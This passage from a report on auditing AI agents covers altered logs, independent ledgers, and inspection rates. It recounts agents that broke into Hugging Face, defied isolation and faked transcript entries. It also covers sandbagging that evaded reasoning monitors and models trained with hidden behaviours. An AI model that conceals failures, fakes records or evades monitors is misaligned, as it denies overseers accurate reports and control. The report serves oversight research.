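| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% |

Only 16 to 22 percent of the evidence came from outside the harness, and all of that was the initial test output or the final code change, neither of which shows what happened in between. Between 4 and 15 percent of the quoted passages did not appear in the material. The rule is imperfect, since human annotators agreed with it on 82 of 100 passages, but that does not explain gaps as wide as the two larger ones.

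To test whether readers would notice a false record, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 records. They changed each copy once, by removing a passage, rewriting one (for instance, turning a failed test into a pass) or adding an event that never happened. They revised their method until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. The examiners and a group of twenty people then judged originals and copies separately. The last column below assumes that one record in twenty is altered.

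| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Chance that an accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 10% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 16% |

Gemini caught the most alterations only because it flagged so many records as altered. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. If one record in twenty were altered, about two-thirds of the records it flagged would be clean.

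Omissions were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the examiners whether aider's records were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Added sentences were easier to spot, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 records that contained one when asked whether the record was faithful. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who asks a model to summarize a log may therefore be given a false statement as fact, even if the model could have detected it.

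Newer models may detect more alterations, since some leave inconsistencies that a careful reader can find. But if the remaining record fits both histories equally well, it can't help even a better reader tell which one occurred, as both Zhao's proof and Blackwell's ordering imply.

### Keeping a second account

A harness has to communicate with the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues put a separate recorder at each of these two points. One logs every request to the model and every reply. The other logs the processes that start and the files that change. Together they produce a ledger that the harness can't alter. The harness can reach the model only through the software that keeps this ledger.

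A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. It finds omissions by looking for anything in the ledger that is missing from the record, and finds additions and rewritten passages by looking for anything in the record that has no counterpart in the ledger. The program needs a short set of rules for each record format, including exemptions for text that the harness is allowed to write itself.

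| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Runs with a DeepSeek model, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

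An auditor would normally have one record and no clean original, so the last three tests are the most relevant. Most of the 37 false alarms had the same cause. A harness sends tool output back to the model so that the model can decide what to do next, but it does not send back the last output of a run. That output appears in the record but not in the model traffic, so the reverse check treated it as an addition. After reading these records, the researchers extended the exemptions to cover such cases, and only one false alarm remained.

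The GPT-5.5 test matters more because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before its first run, since adjusting the rules after seeing the answers can make any method look good. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query reported missing material in 15 of them, and it was correct because SWE-agent's rejected calls were missing. The last two tests together produced no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2 percent.

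The exemptions also let some alterations go undetected. A harness can rewrite the last tool output if the check ignores it, and one of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test was made this way. In another test, a model that knew the rules tried to add false passages that the check would accept. The check rejected new text in all 65 attempts but accepted genuine sentences copied from elsewhere in the record in all 35. The researchers then allowed each sentence in the ledger to match only one in the record. This stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

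A harness might also show the model the same false result that it writes in the record. The researchers built one that changed a failed test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the log of model traffic contained the false result too. The other half of the ledger recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate whether it succeeded. That code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An exit code gives no further detail, so it would not expose a false account of which test had failed.

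All of this assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. Otherwise the auditor needs a copy held by someone else, and the model's provider may have one. In the GPT-5.5 test, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. However, the tests covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and Dai and colleagues had only one provider's copies to compare.

The comparison has to be mechanical, at least with these examiners. When Dai and colleagues gave them the ledger alongside the record, the examiners named the fault no more often than before. In the payment job, a ledger would contain the yen warning, because the harness had to send the file's text to the model. It would also list the programs that ran, which could help the engineer establish that none was a yen test. But the two checks test only whether the record matches the run, so if the harness had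 logged the run faithfully, they would report nothing wrong even though the repair was incomplete.

### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could learn from the records. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had left for one another in a software repository's cache.

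Some findings needed only evidence that something had happened. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the messages showed that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. More records might change the counts, but not the finding that the isolation had failed.

Negative findings were less certain. METR found no case in which an agent had succeeded in deleting messages or editing its transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out. According to OpenAI, by July 19 agents had administrator permissions on the system that held the messages, which OpenAI did not copy until July 20.

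The investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Most transcripts were missing small parts, however, so the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 percent of that activity. This method can reveal a missing agent only if that agent wrote on the board, and some agents also passed files through other services.

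About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. The agents had found a way to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only obvious, small-scale tests like this, but subtler ones would be harder to find. Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents an entry did not hold here. An independent log of the commands that actually ran might have exposed the false entries. A second log of model traffic would not have, since the false output would have appeared there too.

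The investigators also depended on OpenAI for what they could examine. The dates OpenAI set for the investigation excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which could have missed agents that used the message board for other purposes. After the investigators pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, including some from the first set. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR states that any removal important to the conclusions was disclosed.

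Three people could not read all the records in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This left them overseeing agents that had read far more than they had. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR saw no sign that the agents it used for analysis had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

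### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system reaches the market, and let the organization using the system monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the times of use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who verified the results.

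Providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which reproduces the Act's text. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a security company's guide, gives the same minimum under Article 26 for organizations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for a rare fault. If a customer first complained about a double charge in yen seven months after the repair, the company could already have lawfully deleted the log.

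None of these logging duties applies yet. The Act was due to apply in full by August 2, 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the requirements for high-risk systems to later dates:

| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

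A system on the market before its date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Article 12 does not specify who should write the log or require a test of its completeness. A harness that kept its own log and silently dropped some of the model's replies might therefore satisfy the wording, if regulators did not consider those replies relevant events. Zhao similarly criticizes the article for requiring recording without naming the records that would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval, but Zhao had not been able to read either. Many agents may also fall outside the rules,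 because an agent's high-risk status depends on its use or on the product it belongs to.

Zhao recommends that standards require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action and regular comparison of the two records. In the email case, the gateway and the authorization server already serve as second writers. A firm could also have the gateway check for a grant before delivering an email, which would prevent the violation as well as record it.

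### The privacy cost of fuller logs

A complete record of an agent's work includes everything the agent read. If the coding agent opened customer files to reproduce the double charge, a ledger of its model traffic would hold a second copy of their details. Shi and DiFranzo warn that full logs may expose sensitive data or proprietary reasoning. They also cite research showing that record-keeping for accountability can make employees feel watched and lead them to resist it.

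Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how an organization may collect, keep or redact evidence. They also prove that omitting one required field can make a policy impossible to check, however many other events the log contains. For example, deleting the recipient from every email record would protect the recipients, but nobody could tell whether a person had approved sending a document to them.

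Zhao suggests that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule requires, with limits on access and retention. Under the email policy, for example, the gateway stores a hash of each attachment, so an auditor can confirm without reading the file that the document sent was the one approved. This protects short or predictable documents less well, because someone who guesses the contents can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash.

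This approach works when the auditor knows the question in advance. Nobody would have thought to keep a field for yen payments, so only a fuller log, one that included customer data, would have preserved the warning the agent read.

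## What to observe and how often to inspect

The engineer could have found the yen fault by reading the files the agent had opened, or by making a test payment in yen. She can't check every run this way, because an agent can finish many jobs in the time she needs to check one. So a developer has to decide which runs to inspect, how often, and what the inspector should look at. Economists have studied how often to inspect since the 1970s, and recent experiments on AI models show what inspectors gain from seeing more.

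### Checking some reports at random

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a borrower who alone knows how much his project earned and a lender who can find out only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the repayment can't depend on what the borrower says, because he would report whatever made it smallest. Townsend showed that if a fixed rule decides when to audit, the borrower should repay a set sum when the project does well and submit to an audit when he asks to pay less, which is roughly how debt and bankruptcy work.

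The lender audits only reports of low earnings because a borrower gains by faking those. A coding agent gains by claiming success, so its overseer should inspect claims of success and can usually accept an admission of failure.

Townsend also found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. Suppose the project earns 200 or 50, the borrower owes 100 after a high return and 20 after a low one, and he loses everything if an audit exposes a lie. With a return of 200, he keeps 100 if he tells the truth and 180 if he gets away with lying. If he doesn't mind risk, auditing 45 percent of low reports is enough to keep him honest, so auditing all of them would waste more than half the cost. Harsher penalties reduce the necessary rate, though never to zero. Later research on taxation found that, in very general circumstances, the principal should audit some reports at random and reward people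 whose reports prove true.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random sampling because AI agents may learn to behave well only when they can predict an inspection. For example, if a developer inspected only the runs with the longest logs, training could teach an agent to hide its failures in runs with shorter logs.

### How likely detection has to be

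Suppose a developer trains an agent on jobs that it sometimes fails. An agent that conceals a failure earns a reward of 1, the same as for a success, unless an inspection exposes it, in which case it earns −L. An honest report of failure earns 0. If p is the chance of detection, concealment earns on average

(1 − p) − pL = 1 − p(1 + L).

Concealment stops benefiting the agent once the chance of detection, p, reaches 1/(1 + L). If L is 9, that threshold is 10 percent. If inspection detects only half of the concealed failures in the runs inspected, the developer has to inspect 20 percent of the runs in which the agent claims success to reach it.

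*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for language-model agents and includes the reward an agent loses by producing a misleading account. If the extra steps needed for a convincing false report reduced the agent's reward by 0.2, a detection rate of 8 percent would be enough.

The developer could also give some reward for an honest report of failure, which makes concealment less tempting but also weakens the incentive to succeed. The table again uses L = 9 and assumes that an inspection finds half the cases.

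| Reward for admitting failure | Detection needed | Runs to inspect | Extra reward for succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 2% | 0.1 |

If success earns a reward of 1 and careful work raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent, careful work raises the average reward by 0.4 when admitting failure earns nothing, but by only 0.2 when admitting failure earns 0.5. Rewarding a separate confession avoids weakening the incentive to work carefully, but it doesn't reduce the reward for a false claim in the main report.

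A larger penalty L allows fewer inspections, but it doesn't reduce the average loss to honest agents from inspectors' mistakes. Suppose inspectors wrongly fail 5 percent of the real successes they examine. With 20 percent of runs inspected and L at 9, a real success loses 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.1 on average. Raising L to 99 cuts the inspection rate to 2 percent, and the average loss remains 0.02 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.1. At the lowest inspection rate that deters concealment, this loss equals the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate, so only a more accurate inspector can reduce it. With an inspector that had Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates in Dai and colleagues' test, an honest agent would lose 0.42/0.85, or about half its reward.

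The threshold of 1/(1 + L) also assumes that training responds to average reward. GRPO breaks this assumption when it divides by the standard deviation within each group of attempts. Suppose that all eight attempts at a job fail, four conceal the failure, four admit it, and L is 9. If no inspection exposes a concealment, each concealing attempt has an advantage of +1. If an inspection exposes one, its reward of −9 raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 3.2. The exposed attempt then has an advantage of only −2.6, while the other three concealing attempts still have about +0.6 each. On average, the update favours concealment until the chance of detection reaches about 28 percent, compared with 10 percent without the division.

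No inspection rate deters conduct that leaves no trace. The chance of detection is the share of runs inspected times the chance that an inspection finds the problem. When L is 9, an inspection that finds fewer than 10 percent of concealed failures can't deter concealment, even if every run is inspected. In the payment job, rereading the test results would never reveal the yen fault, while running a single yen payment would reveal it almost every time. When the harness has dropped part of a run, the developer may need a second writer before inspection can work.

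If evidence of a fault lasts, an inspector has more than one chance to find it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and finds 80 percent of the faults in them. Multiplying the share of controls inspected by the detection rate gives a 32 percent chance of finding a given fault in one audit, which rises to 69 percent over three. The book recommends better detection or better targeting over more auditors. But increasing the number of controls inspected has the same effect as raising the detection rate by the same proportion, so the better choice depends on which costs less.

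### Keeping to the inspection rate

A small number of inspections spread evenly across all reports may not deter any concealment. Suppose that deterrence requires inspecting 20 percent of success reports, and the developer can inspect 10 reports out of 100. At a uniform rate of 10 percent, the agent always benefits from concealment. If the developer instead uses all 10 inspections on the 50 reports that concern payment code, she inspects 20 percent of them and deters concealment there, but not in the other 50.

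*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how to divide audits among people who claim benefits of different sizes. In the solution, the audit rate for a claim rises with what the claim pays and falls with the penalty for making it falsely, so that no false claim stands out as the most profitable. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) shows that a principal who can audit only a fixed number of claimants does best by combining targeted random audits with adjustments to what each claimant receives.

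Both models assume that the principal carries out the audits she has announced. But if deterrence works, nearly every inspection finds nothing, and an inspector rewarded for finding faults has little reason to keep looking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed this problem for two AI models in training, a solver that does the work and an auditor that decides whether to check it.

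Suppose the auditor gains 1 point for each concealed failure it catches and loses 0.1 points for each inspection, and inspections always find concealed failures. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the solver conceals failures in more than 10 percent of its reports. In equilibrium, the solver conceals failures in 10 percent of reports, and the auditor inspects just often enough that the solver gains nothing by concealing more. Raising L, the solver's loss when caught, from 9 to 19 lowers the equilibrium inspection rate from 10 to 5 percent but leaves the concealment rate at 10 percent.

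Das and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about penalties because their principal commits to audit rates in advance. They prove that, with this commitment, heavier penalties or cheaper audits can only help the principal. A developer can make this commitment by having software choose which runs to inspect, regardless of what earlier inspections found.

Agarwal and colleagues instead adjust the rewards of both models during training. On programming tasks with a small model, this reduced hallucinated solutions by up to 52 percent compared with the best alternatives. A solver trained without an auditor learned to decline almost every problem, which is a risk when declining is made too attractive relative to succeeding.

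The cost of inspection also affects whether to use an agent at all. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* models a fixed cost of verifying every job and finds that this cost can make delegation unprofitable, though it doesn't change the agent's best share of the reward.

### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A developer can have a second model monitor this text, the agent's actions, or both. The informativeness principle implies that reading the reasoning is useful only if it reveals something about the agent's conduct that the actions don't.

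In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) use "uplift" to mean a reasoning monitor's improvement over a monitor that sees only actions, and they recommend that developers publish it. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures it against a monitor that sees only the prompt. If 95 percent of runs are honest, a monitor that calls every run honest is right 95 percent of the time, so a reasoning monitor with 96 percent accuracy adds only one percentage point.

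In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of tests for whether a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types:

- whether the reasoning reveals that something added to the prompt influenced the answer;
- whether it shows the steps the model used, such as the theorems it applied;
- whether it predicts some property of the final answer.

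Later experiments suggest that seeing an agent's reasoning helps monitors most when it reveals something the agent's actions or final answer do not. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that seeing the reasoning improved detection when an agent mentioned a secret side task there but left no sign of it in its tool calls. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. Monitors that could not see the reasoning did much worse than those that could. In several examples, the model's reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced its final answer, but the answer did not.

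Reasoning is a less reliable signal when the model can control what it writes. OpenAI tested this with sandbagging, where deliberate mistakes look the same as honest ones, so a monitor can learn almost nothing from the action. When told to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. With L at 9, a detection rate that low would barely deter concealment even if the developer inspected every answer.

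Showing a monitor more of the run did not solve this problem. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring examined the full run but caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes by either model. It was a general monitor for misbehaviour, whereas the reasoning-only monitor checked specifically for sandbagging.

Monitoring worked better when the misconduct required written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems during programming jobs. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs little written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that an agent can write down useful facts without revealing what they are for. The monitor in the mathematics test also knew what kind of side task to look for.

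Models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated their time horizons for mathematics without written reasoning, meaning the length of problem a model can solve half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI also found that monitors that saw both reasoning and actions did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

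*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that action-only monitors worked better on Astra. An agent has to do something observable to delete files or leave its test environment, even if it writes little beforehand. A developer worried about destructive actions may therefore gain more from a complete record of commands. Detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, requires evidence of what the model could have done. Training a model against any detector can also make that detector less reliable, because the model may learn to hide the evidence instead of changing its behavior.

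### What auditors gain from more access

Monitors judge individual runs, but an auditor may want to know whether a model has a hidden tendency that appears only in some runs. Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to test such audits. According to Li et al., Marks's team used a reward model with exploitable faults to train a model with a hidden objective, gave teams of auditors different access to the trained model, and compared how well different techniques helped them diagnose the problem.

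In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison using an AI auditor. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and not to confess to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

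| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write next | 53.2% |
| The model's completions of answers begun for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers after a change to internal activity meant to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

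The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, its success rate was about 35 percent, no better than with chat alone. The auditor had the same access to the audited model with or without the helper, so the difference came from how well it used that access.

The value of each tool also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. With raw-text continuations, the auditor succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of the first half, but the tool helped much less with the second. This is probably because a model trained on documents about itself reproduces parts of them when it continues raw text, while a model trained on conversations has no such documents to reproduce.

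Access to the models' internal activity was of limited help. Among models given the weaker training against confessing, tools that used this activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations.

Two of the tools in the table lowered the success rate, even though the auditor was free to ignore them. The auditor could write only 25,000 tokens, so using a poor tool left less room for better ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors sometimes used a tool too little, mistook noise for evidence, or had useful evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion from it. A developer should therefore test a new source of evidence with the auditor who will use it, in the time that auditor will have.

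### A few reliable labels and many cheap ones

A developer can also use inspection results to train a model that judges other runs, but she has to choose between a few careful judgements and many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using questions with two possible answers. They set the cost of a correct label at $1 and the cost of a label from a small, less accurate model at $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

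| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, the developer can't buy enough correct labels to teach the model much, so cheap ones are better. With a large budget, she can buy all the correct labels she needs. With a budget in between, cheap labels produce most of the model's improvement and correct ones add to it. At a budget of $257, 90 percent of the labels are cheap, but she spends roughly half the money on correct ones.

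More capable models may need fewer labels of either kind. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy on a broad test of knowledge with about ten correct examples, though Mallen and Belrose could not rule out that OpenAI's earlier training had made this easier.

They also tried spending the $1 labels on the questions where the partly trained model was least certain. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Later work develops the same idea. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) keeps a model's cheap labels where the model is confident and buys expert labels for the rest, using only as many as it needs to keep errors within a chosen limit. In *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove, under simplifying assumptions, a limit on the losses from a rule that buys labels selectively within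 a fixed budget.

Selecting by uncertainty works poorly when all the easy-to-get labels are wrong in the same way. In the payment job, the easy-to-get label is a pass from the test suite, and the reliable one is an inspection that includes a yen payment. A model trained on test results would learn that repairs like this one are sound. It would be confident about them, so the developer would never select them for inspection.

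An overseer can catch faults that tests miss by inspecting some of an agent's runs at random, including those that look safe. If 2 percent of runs have such a fault, and an inspection always finds it, 100 random inspections will find two on average. The chance of finding none is about 13 percent with 100 inspections and 0.2 percent with 300.
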